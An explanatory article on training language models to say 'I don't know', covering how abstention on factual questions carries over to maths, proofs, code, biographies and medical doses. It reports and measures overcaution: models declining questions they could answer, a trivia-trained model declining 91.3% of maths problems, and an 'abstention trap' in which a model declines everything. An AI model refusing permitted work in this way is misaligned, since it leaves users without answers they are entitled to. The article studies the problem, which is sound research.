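# Does training a language model to say "I don't know" on factual questions change how it handles other tasks?

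## How models are trained to decline factual questions

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, first from a very large body of writing (pre-training) and then from a smaller set of examples showing the behaviour their developers want (fine-tuning). When asked about an obscure fact, a model will often produce a fluent but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. One remedy is to teach the model to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or something similar when its answer would probably be wrong. Abstention training is any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with that aim.

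Most abstention training uses closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a short factual question with no documents attached and has to answer from what its parameters store. The questions often come from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) draws on TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions. A script can grade each response by checking whether it contains the reference answer, and on TriviaQA this check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. Abstention training needs automatic grading to sort tens of thousands of questions by whether a particular model can answer them, which is probably one reason it so rarely starts from essays or biographies.

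### Why ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing

A developer who fine-tunes a model on correct question-and-answer pairs will include some answers that the model has not stored. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give the example "Where is Benedict located?" in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* PaLM 2-S, a Google model, answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts, but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. Fine-tuning on that pair pushes the model towards giving a specific place name that nothing in its parameters supports. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that training a model only on correct answers teaches it to guess.

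Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more exact account. A model has trouble fitting the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, because pre-training left no useful association to build on. It can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. In symbols, it learns the one distribution of responses that does best over the whole unfamiliar set:

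$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training target for question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call the distribution $P$ a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the content of the question. They hypothesize that the model falls back on $P$ whenever a new question is unfamiliar. The model would then make up a plausible answer if the unfamiliar questions in its training data were paired with real answers, and abstain if they were paired with "I don't know".

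Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on three versions of TriviaQA. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions grew less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model abstained more instead. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random, and the model trained on it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So discrimination, the degree to which a model's abstentions separate what it would get wrong from what it would get right, comes from the placement of the labels rather than their number.

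How much harm the ordinary recipe does depends on how long it runs. Gekhman and colleagues held the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts in it, counting a fact as unknown if none of 170 attempts produced it. A simple linear fit described the accuracy on held-out questions well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. The model learned the unknown examples late, and stopping early avoided most of the damage. Past that point the damage reached facts the model already had. After training to convergence on unknown examples alone, it answered 55.8% of the test questions it had previously got right most reliably, against 95.6% with early stopping.

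Ordinary fine-tuning also removes any tendency the model had to abstain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers, then tested them on four sets of factual questions without giving them documents. Wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% for the Llama model and from 61.4% to 78.7% for the Qwen model. Both models went from declining roughly 15% of the questions to declining none.

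### Building the "I don't know" data

The remedy is to relabel the questions that the model cannot answer. Cheng and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Put a TriviaQA question to the model ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling for its answers to vary.
2. Compute the share of the ten answers that are correct.
3. Compare that share with a cut-off.
4. If the share reaches the cut-off, keep one of the model's own correct answers as the training target. If it falls short, the target becomes a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

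Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual on the relabelled set. Which questions the model learns to decline depends largely on the cut-off, the share of sampled answers that must be correct for a question to keep its answer. Cheng and colleagues set theirs at 1.0 by default, so one wrong answer in ten changes the label to "I don't know". *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) follows nearly the same recipe, on 8,000 questions balanced between ones the model could and could not answer, but with a cut-off of 0.1. If a model names the first president of the United States correctly in nine samples out of ten, and the capital of Belize's Toledo District in one out of ten, a cut-off of 1.0 trains it to decline both questions, while a cut-off of 0.1 trains it to answer both.

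| Question | Correct samples | Label at cut-off 0.1 | Label at cut-off 0.5 | Label at cut-off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US president | 9 of 10 | George Washington | George Washington | "I don't know" |
| Capital of Toledo District | 1 of 10 | Punta Gorda | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

A very low cut-off trains the model to answer both questions, even the one it gets wrong nine times in ten. A very high cut-off trains it to decline both, even the one it nearly always gets right, so the training labels themselves include over-abstention.

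With the cut-off at 1.0, a question counts as known only if the model answered it correctly in all ten samples. At this setting, Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat declined over two-fifths of the questions it knew, or 19.2% of all test questions. Even this understates the loss, because their main score, the "truthful rate", uses the same cut-off and so credits the model for declining questions it had answered correctly in nine of ten samples.

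Other researchers define unknown questions differently. Wei and colleagues sample 256 answers and mark a question as unknown only if all of them are wrong, so one lucky guess makes it count as answerable. Zhang and colleagues, in their basic method, compare a single answer with the reference. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping all ten samples as separate training examples and replacing each wrong one with "I don't know", so that a question answered correctly nine times in ten contributes nine answers and one abstention. With this method, the model abstained on 67.7% of the TriviaQA questions that it could not answer before or after training, up from 47.7% with the 0.1 cut-off. Over-abstention also rose, from 9.9% to 15.9%.

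The labels also have to be built from the answers of the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels built from the answers of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, its correct answers fell from 28.6% of the test set to 18.4% and 8.9%. Those label sets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which may explain part of the drop, but a drop is what one would expect from Kang's random-label experiment.

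### Replacing the answer or adding a doubt

Abstention training can use two kinds of target for a question whose answer the model doesn't know, and reports do not always distinguish them. For example, the reference answer to "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" is Miami. With replacement, the target is "I don't know" or an equivalent, and omits Miami. With what Zhang and colleagues call padding, the target is Miami, followed by a fixed question asking whether the model is sure, and then "I am unsure".

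Only replacement trains a model to abstain in the strict sense. A padded model answers every question and adds a verdict on its certainty, which someone else must use to decide whether to discard the answer. Such a hedged answer would count as partial abstention in *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024). Zhang and colleagues prefer padding for their main experiments because replacement discards correct answers the model could learn from, and because it lets the model give an answer or express doubt, but not both. However, it follows from the previous argument that padding still trains the model to write answers it does not know.

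The choice between padding and replacement also affects what the results measure. For padded models, Zhang and colleagues mostly report average precision, which is high when the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model can score well on this and still never decline a question. For their replacement variant, they report a more direct measure, the share of answered questions that the model got right. On factual questions from ParaRel, in subjects that the training set covered, the 13-billion-parameter version answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right.

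### Preferences and rewards

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better, so it can show the model that "I don't know" is a bad response to a question it can answer. Fine-tuning on fixed labels never shows it this. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on half of their data, then sampled its responses to the other half. For known questions, they marked a correct answer as better than "I don't know". For unknown questions, they marked "I don't know" as better than the model's wrong answer. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the fine-tuned model. Correct answers recovered from 28.6% to 39.3% of the test set, while abstentions on questions labelled unknown fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

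Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without anyone first labeling which questions it can answer. The model generates responses, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most such training uses a two-way reward, for right and not right, under which an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Wei and colleagues use a three-way reward instead, in which a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Their algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and compares each score with the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward gives them 0 and −1, so the abstention scores above the average of −0.5. In a group with two correct answers and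 one abstention, the average is about 0.67, and the abstention scores below it. Whether training favors abstaining on a question therefore depends on how well the model can currently answer it.

The size of the rewards affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, in tests with documents supplied, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead adjusts the penalty for a wrong answer, which sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

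Three-way rewards can also lead a model into what *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the highest reward in those groups. The model may start declining every question before it has found the answers it could give. Once all the responses in a group are alike, they earn the same reward and learning stops. After an initial stage that mixes in a two-way reward, KARL rewards abstention only when no response in the group is correct, and penalises it otherwise. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, a Llama model trained this way answered 42.7% correctly and declined 40.6%, against 34.9% and 53.6% under the fixed three-way reward. It also gave more wrong answers (16.7% against 11.5%), so part of the gain comes from answering more often.

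### Abstaining and safety refusal

Models also decline harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. This is called safety refusal. The wording can be nearly identical to that used to decline a factual question ("I'm not able to…"), but the reasons differ. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both, and sort the reasons for it into the nature of the query, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. In the narrower sense, abstention covers only the first two.

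Yang and colleagues note that people decide which requests are harmful, whereas the boundary between known and unknown usually depends on the model and will be different for a larger one. They also tested whether abstention training disturbed safety refusal, using 700 prompts that could elicit harmful responses. A judge model, GPT-4o, rated 666 responses safe before training and 662 or 669 afterwards, depending on the method. It rated none unsafe at any point. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test could not show a reduction in unsafe responses because there were none before training.

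### From trivia to everything else

The typical training set contains only short factual questions, but users also ask models to do sums, write biographies, summarise contracts and answer questions that have no answer. Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues all report that trained abstention carries over to questions unlike those in the training set. But how a model handles other tasks depends on more than the questions it was trained on. Wei and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, of which the original model solved 83.0%. After fine-tuning on factual questions with "I don't know" in place of the unknown answers, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. After training on the same factual questions with the three-way reward instead, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

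## When declining on a new task is wanted and when it is not

Wei and colleagues' original model could solve most of the grade-school maths problems, so the trained version that declined almost none of them is clearly better than the one that declined nearly all. On a much harder set, the version that declines more could be better, because a model that would get nine problems in ten wrong ought to decline most of them. Whether abstention training has helped or harmed performance on a new task therefore depends on which problems the model declines and how harmful a wrong answer would be.

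### Discrimination and threshold

How often a model abstains depends on its discrimination (how well it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong) and its threshold (the chance of being right below which it abstains). Abstention can rise on a new task because the model detects its likely failures there, or because it has become more willing to decline any task.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 maths problems and declines none. After it is trained to say "I don't know" on trivia questions, it might abstain selectively, declining 8 of the 10 problems it would have got wrong and 3 of the 90 it would have solved. Or it might abstain uniformly, declining one problem in five whether or not it could have solved it. In the table, a right answer scores +1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores either −1 or −9.

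| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80 | 0 |
| Selective abstention | 87 | 2 | 11 | 98% | 85 | 69 |
| Uniform abstention | 72 | 8 | 20 | 90% | 64 | 0 |
| Selective, but more cautious | 76.4 | 0.5 | 23.1 | 99% | 75.9 | 71.9 |

At a penalty of 1, selective abstention raises the score from 80 to 85, while uniform abstention lowers it to 64. Accuracy when answering (correct answers divided by questions answered) rises to about 98% with selective abstention and stays at 90% with uniform abstention.

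The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. Let $H$ be the share of its would-be wrong answers that a model declines, and $F$ the share of its would-be right answers that it declines. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination is $d'$, and $c$ (the "criterion") reflects the threshold, with lower values for a model that abstains more readily. Uniform abstention has $H = F = 0.2$, so $d' = 0$. Selective abstention has $H = 0.8$ and $F \approx 0.03$, so $d' \approx 2.7$ and $c \approx 0.5$. If this model keeps the same $d'$ but becomes cautious enough to decline 95% of its failures, the formula implies that it also declines 15% of its successes,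 and $c$ falls to about −0.3. Its accuracy when answering is now over 99%, but at a penalty of 1 its score is below what it had before any training. Higher accuracy when answering is therefore not enough to show that abstention training has been worthwhile.

Models seem to decide whether to abstain in something like these two steps, forming a level of confidence and then comparing it with a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded how confident four models were in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the other explanations they tried, such as the wording and topic of the question. They estimated each model's threshold as the confidence at which it was equally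 likely to answer or abstain. They also changed one model's internal activations, and it abstained less when they pushed it towards high confidence and more when they pushed it towards low confidence. They didn't train any of the models to abstain for the experiment, so the results don't show which of the two steps such training changes.

System prompts affect how readily a model declines questions more than how well it picks out the ones it would get wrong. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure the second ability as the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of answering it incorrectly. They gave five models the same factual questions under four system prompts, some more cautious than others. On average, the abstention rate varied by 39% of its mean, and the correlation by only 9%. *System Prompts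 Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same analysis to safety refusals, counting a declined unsafe request as a hit and a declined safe one as a false alarm.

Extra caution can greatly reduce a model's success on tasks it should carry out if its threshold for abstaining is already about right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It added a prompt telling them to check each request and to stop if anything was unclear, contradictory or impossible. Claude Opus 4.7's correct abstentions rose from 79.0% to 92.9%, but its success on the tasks it should have carried out fell from 76.1% to 56.4%. Its $d'$ hardly changed, going from 1.73 to 1.77. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been abstaining too little, gained more than it lost. Its correct abstentions rose from 44.0% to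 75.1%, its success on the tasks it should have carried out fell from 91.7% to 84.7%, and its $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 1.90. The prompt's writers knew which kinds of problem the benchmark contained, which may be why the prompt helped this model recognise them.

Training changes a model's weights and could have different effects. The closest evidence is from *Sensitivity or Criterion?* by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), who asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. The researchers trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been pushed towards saying yes. On six other benchmarks, the models became readier to act in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score, but their ability to tell when they should act stayed the same. Accuracy rose where a model was initially too reluctant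 to act and mostly fell where it was too ready.

Dong and colleagues also trained the models on the correct answers to their tool questions. Accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, but this improved ability to tell cases apart did not carry over to the other benchmarks. If abstention training works the same way, a model trained on trivia would also be cautious on new tasks, but unable to tell when caution is needed. This evidence is only suggestive, because these models learned to act more often, not less, and partly learned to prefer the word "yes".

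### What a wrong answer costs

The right threshold follows from the cost of an error. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should answer when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, with $\lambda = 3$ it is 75% and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 90%. If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering is worth 0.6 on average at $\lambda = 1$, 0.2 at $\lambda = 3$ and −1 at $\lambda = 9$. The model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third, although its chance of being right is the same in all three.

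No single threshold can therefore suit every task. In the table above, the more cautious model scores lower than the less cautious one at a penalty of 1 (75.9 against 85) but higher at a penalty of 9 (71.9 against 69), although both have the same discrimination. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports the same pattern in a small model trained on logic puzzles under six different penalties, with each version scored under all six. The version trained without a penalty did best when errors carried no penalty, averaging 0.837 per puzzle, but fell to −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 when the penalty was 20.

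The cost rule also gives a way to judge the abstention that trivia training brings to another task. Compared with the model before training, and provided that its remaining answers stay the same, the score changes by

$$\lambda \times (\text{errors avoided}) - (\text{right answers lost}).$$

The added abstention is wanted if $\lambda$ times the number of errors avoided is greater than the number of right answers lost, where $\lambda$ is how much an error matters on the task relative to a right answer. If it is smaller, the abstention is collateral, because a habit learned elsewhere makes the model do worse on the new task. In the worked example, selective abstention avoids 8 errors and loses 3 right answers, so it is worthwhile whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.375. The 3 lost answers are still over-abstention, but the avoided errors outweigh them in that case.

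Uniform abstention is never the best policy. It avoids 2 errors but loses 18 right answers, so it improves the score only when $\lambda$ is above 9. The threshold for answering is then above 90%, so a model that is right 90% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones should decline everything.

### Applying the rule to harder cases

The rule of declining when unsure is based on the assumptions that the user cannot check the answer, that an answer is either right or wrong, and that declining has no downside. These assumptions are reasonable for trivia but often wrong for other tasks.

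If a user checks a failed proof and spots the mistake, they have lost only the time spent checking. Let $p$ be the probability that the proof is correct, and $k$ the checking time as a fraction of what a correct proof is worth. The user spends that time whether or not the proof is correct, so an attempt is worth $p - k$ on average. If a correct proof is worth ten hours of work and takes one hour to check, $k$ is 0.1, and a one-in-five chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. Declining outright would also deprive the user of any steps that were sound. *Honesty over Accuracy* includes checking time in $\lambda$, and notes that it ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for formal proofs. For proofs, the useful skill to carry over from trivia training is recognising and flagging doubtful steps.

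**When code has a test suite**, a computer can check each attempt in seconds, so $k$ is close to zero and almost any chance of success justifies an attempt. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. If it declined whenever its chance was below 50%, as it might on trivia, it would miss all of those solutions. The model should still say when its code fails the tests or when the tests leave out something important. This reasoning also holds only if failed attempts do no damage. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight before finding out that they could not book a suitable replacement.

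When a model knows only part of a biography, it should apply the rule to each claim rather than to the whole biography. Suppose it could write ten claims, five of them 95% likely to be right and five 30% likely, with $\lambda = 1$. Writing all ten is worth 2.5 on average, writing only the five reliable ones is worth 4.5, and declining is worth 0. Trivia training is useful here if it helps the model identify the five doubtful claims, but the model then has to omit or hedge them instead of replying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list hedging, omitting details and asking questions among the other ways a model can signal uncertainty. They also note that it would be natural to grade a biography by its number of errors, although their own framework treats a response with any falsehood as an error.

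The chance of being right depends on how precise the answer has to be. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and an answer of 25 counts as partially correct. Partial answers and abstentions both get zero on the paper's main score, but someone who needs a rough figure would much prefer 25 to no answer. A model that is likely to get the decimal wrong should round or give a range, and abstain only if any range narrow enough to be useful would probably be wrong too.

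Training a model to say "I don't know" on factual questions should not stop it from inventing details in fiction. An invented character has no real birthplace for the model to get wrong, and if it declined to write the story, the user wouldn't get what they asked for. The model's doubts about facts matter only where the user wants the setting to be accurate, such as the date of a real battle in a historical novel.

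*Honesty over Accuracy* suggests $\lambda = 100$ for medical diagnosis, which gives a threshold of 99%. If a drug dose is as critical, a model that is 95% sure of the figure should withhold it, though it should answer a trivia question with the same confidence. The ability to detect doubt should carry over from trivia, but trivia's 50% threshold would be dangerously low for a dose. Declining can also do harm, because a patient without an answer may guess or miss a dose. If that harm is given a penalty of $a$, the threshold becomes $(\lambda - a)/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 100$ and $a = 10$, it falls to 89%, and the model that is 95% sure should answer. Referring the patient to a pharmacist or the package leaflet reduces $a$ and makes declining more acceptable.

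When a problem is missing a premise, the model should ask for it. If a user asks how long a 300-mile drive takes without giving a speed, the model can't determine the answer from stored knowledge. A bare "I don't know" avoids inventing a speed but doesn't tell the user what to supply. Trivia training offers little practice with this, since every question in a set like TriviaQA has an answer. The model would have to extend its willingness to decline from facts it doesn't know to questions that leave out necessary information. Liu and colleagues count asking for the missing information as a correct abstention. On their tasks with a missing detail, the best of 17 agents both acted on the complete version and abstained on the incomplete one in 69% of cases.

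### Users with different tolerance for error

One objection is that it makes little sense to call an abstention wanted or collateral without saying for whom, because the harm an error does depends on the user as well as the task. An abstention that annoys a student testing a hunch might reassure a lawyer who asks the same question for a court filing. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a question that a model should answer when the stakes are low and defer on when they are high. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the users.

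This is a good argument against training one fixed threshold into a model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes rewards with a fixed penalty for the same reason. But users can still agree on some comparisons. In the worked example, selective abstention scores $87 - 2\lambda$ and uniform abstention scores $72 - 8\lambda$, so every user should prefer the selective model, whatever penalty $\lambda$ they assign to an error. They may disagree about whether to prefer it to the original model, since a user who doesn't penalize errors would keep the original's 90 right answers.

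Users could also state their own threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This penalty is the cost rule solved for $\lambda$. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. They argue that a single model could be best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, but that leaving it unstated forces a trade-off.

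So far, models have been poor at following such instructions. Wu and colleagues told six models from 2024 how many points they would gain or lose on difficult science questions. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, the models should have declined every question, but they declined only 6% to 42%. They declined 93% to 99% of the time when offered a plain gamble with the same payoffs. The models could evidently weigh gains against losses, but they did not do so when answering questions. Unless a model can adjust its threshold for declining at run time, its developer has to choose a default that will be too cautious for some users and too bold for others.

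### What a sound test has to count

Many tests of abstention use questions with no answer and report how many the model declines, so a model that declines everything scores 100%. To detect this, a test needs an answerable control, which is a set of similar questions that the model can answer. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and decline the other. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so one that always declines scores zero. One that declines at random with probability $q$ gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

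A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers still needs a control. The benchmark from Jackson and colleagues scores a wrong answer at −1, and most of the 36 models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among them.

Even on answerable questions, abstentions can be hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on trivia, Wei and colleagues' model answered 8.7% of the maths problems and solved 2.4%, so it was right on only 28% of those it attempted. If it had declined at random and kept its original ability, it would have been right on at least 83% of them. Either it mostly declined problems it could solve, or the training also damaged its maths. We can't tell which without knowing how it would have answered the problems it declined. Pan and colleagues get such answers by asking only the declined questions again, with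 a prompt that no longer allows abstention.

A sound transfer test would therefore record the following for each task, before and after abstention training and on the same questions:

1. The number of answerable questions that the model gets right, gets wrong and declines when it is free to abstain.
2. The number of declined questions that it gets right and wrong when it has to answer.
3. The number of questions that move from right to declined, from wrong to declined, and from right to wrong. Yang and colleagues' prudence and over-conservativeness scores summarise changes of this kind.
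4. The number of matched unanswerable questions that it declines, and how often it gives the correct reason.
5. The number of hedged, partial or rounded answers, kept separate from both full answers and abstentions.

The forced answers from the second run let us calculate $H$ and $F$, and from those $d'$ and $c$. These answers are less reliable for a heavily trained model, which may keep declining even when the prompt forbids it. In that case, the model's answers from before training can replace the missing ones, but only if we assume that training did not affect its ability.

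## The claim that refusal is a general skill

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues claimed that abstention, which they call refusal, is a "meta-skill": an ability that a model learns on some tasks and can then use on others. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model that learns to abstain on some datasets also abstains sensibly on datasets it has not seen.
2. Training on more datasets makes it better at this.
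3. The model has therefore learned a general ability, which does not depend on any particular task.

The third step does not follow from the first two alone. A model could do well on an unseen dataset because it has learned a narrower skill, such as recognizing obscure names in short questions. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how, and how much, the unseen datasets differ from the training data.

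### The design

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether abstention carries over to new subjects. They sorted ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, into 31 subject areas. They trained on 5,575 questions from the first 15 areas and tested on 13,974 from the other 16. They split MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the same way. They used three open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared their method, R-Tuning, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and correct answers.

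The training set for the second test combined five datasets: ParaRel, MMLU, WiCE, FEVER and HotpotQA. In WiCE and FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in HotpotQA it answers questions by combining facts from several passages. The unseen test was the question-answering part of HaluEval.

The main measure was average precision. To calculate it, rank all the model's answers from most to least confident. Let $P(k)$ be the share of the top $k$ answers that are right, and $R(k)$ the share of all the right answers that appear in the top $k$. Then

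$$AP = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[R(k) - R(k-1)\right] P(k), \qquad R(0) = 0.$$

Suppose a model gives four answers, two of them right. If the right answers rank first and second, average precision is 100%. If they rank first and third, it is $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3})/2$, or 83%. If they rank third and fourth, it is 42%.

Average precision ignores the threshold, and it also rises when a model gets more answers right. A model that ranks its answers at random gets a score close to its accuracy, which is roughly 25% if it guesses among four options. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 25% on MMLU under both kinds of training, so those results provide almost no evidence about abstention.

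### New subjects in the same dataset

On subjects outside the training set, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons.

| Dataset | Model size | Familiar subjects: R-Tuning / ordinary | New subjects: R-Tuning / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 3B | 93.23 / 92.89 | 69.41 / 68.42 |
| ParaRel | 7B | 93.64 / 93.32 | 74.61 / 78.08 |
| ParaRel | 13B | 94.44 / 94.00 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
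| MMLU | 3B | 24.96 / 24.19 | 24.75 / 26.08 |
| MMLU | 7B | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.69 / 66.38 |
| MMLU | 13B | 68.87 / 51.93 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

Both large gains are at 13 billion parameters. On ParaRel, most of the gain arises because the ordinary model's score fell from 78.08 at 7 billion parameters to 64.12 at 13 billion, while R-Tuning's score rose by less than three points. Zhang and colleagues think that ordinary fine-tuning left the larger model's confidence poorly matched to its accuracy. That may be right, but R-Tuning's advantage then depends on how badly the ordinary model did. At 7 billion parameters, R-Tuning scored lower than the ordinary model. A variant that labelled the training questions by how much the model's sampled answers disagreed also scored lower, at 76.44 against 78.08.

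The replacement variant, trained to say "I don't know", better shows actual abstention. Zhang and colleagues report how often it answered, and how often the original model was right on the questions the trained model answered. From these figures we can calculate how often the trained model declined questions the original got wrong and how often it declined questions the original got right. Those two rates give its discrimination, $d'$.

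| Dataset and model | Wrong answers declined, familiar → new | Right answers declined, familiar → new | $d'$, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 80% → 69% | 12% → 37% | 2.0 → 0.8 |
| ParaRel, 7B | 80% → 84% | 16% → 49% | 1.9 → 1.0 |
| ParaRel, 13B | 84% → 86% | 17% → 40% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| MMLU, 13B | 68% → 65% | 43% → 37% | 0.6 → 0.7 |

On ParaRel's new subjects, all three models still distinguished their likely failures from their likely successes better than chance, which gives the first step of the argument some support. But their discrimination fell by a third to three-fifths, even though the questions had the same form and came from the same collection. The two larger models continued to decline most of their errors, but declined two to three times as many right answers. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model's discrimination was weak from the start and did not get worse.

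Good performance on familiar subjects also doesn't predict how readily a model will answer questions on new ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a training method that pushes the model towards either the right answer or "unknown" on each question, depending on which the model already gives the higher probability. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 48% of the questions and got 88% of those right, close to the replacement variant's 44% and 87%. On new subjects, it answered 56% and got 60% of those right, while the replacement variant answered 30% and got 76% of those right.

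### More datasets in the mixture

After training on the five-dataset mixture, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on HaluEval at every model size, but by only 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points. HaluEval also resembles HotpotQA, one of the datasets in the mixture. Both supply background text and ask for comparisons, such as which of two magazines started first or which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles. R-Tuning led by 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA, and a model that had learned to judge its answers to this kind of question would probably do somewhat better on HaluEval too.

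R-Tuning also did not help on every dataset in the mixture. Its average score over all six test sets was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning at each model size. On MMLU, however, it scored lower at all three sizes, by margins that ranged from slight to large (54.19 against 63.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model), and on WiCE it scored lower at two of the three. These results are hard to explain by a single ability, since the model ranks its answers better after training on one dataset and worse after training on another.

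No one has directly tested the claim that more datasets help more. A direct test would be to train one model on a single dataset, another on three and another on five, with the same number of training examples for each, and compare their HaluEval scores. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either one dataset or the full mixture, but reported HaluEval scores only for the mixture. On ParaRel, where they reported both, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 94.44 on familiar subjects after training on ParaRel alone and 77.69 after training on the mixture. The two scores may come from different test questions, so they aren't proof that mixing did harm, but there is no sign in them that it helped.

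### From one trivia collection to another

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 5,325 questions from Natural Questions that have a single clear reading. They compared the model's responses before and after training, using two scores:

- **Prudence** is the share of questions the model declines after training, out of those it got right neither before nor after.
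- **Over-conservativeness** is the share of questions the model declines after training, out of those it got right before.

Suppose a model originally gets 60 of 100 questions right and learns to get 4 more right. If it then declines 24 of the remaining 36 and 9 of the original 60, its prudence is 67% (24/36) and its over-conservativeness is 15% (9/60). These scores are close to the shares of would-be wrong and would-be right answers that a model declines, so they also give an approximate $d'$.

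| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA → new questions | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA → new questions | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 33.77 → 19.81 | 12.50 → 5.03 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
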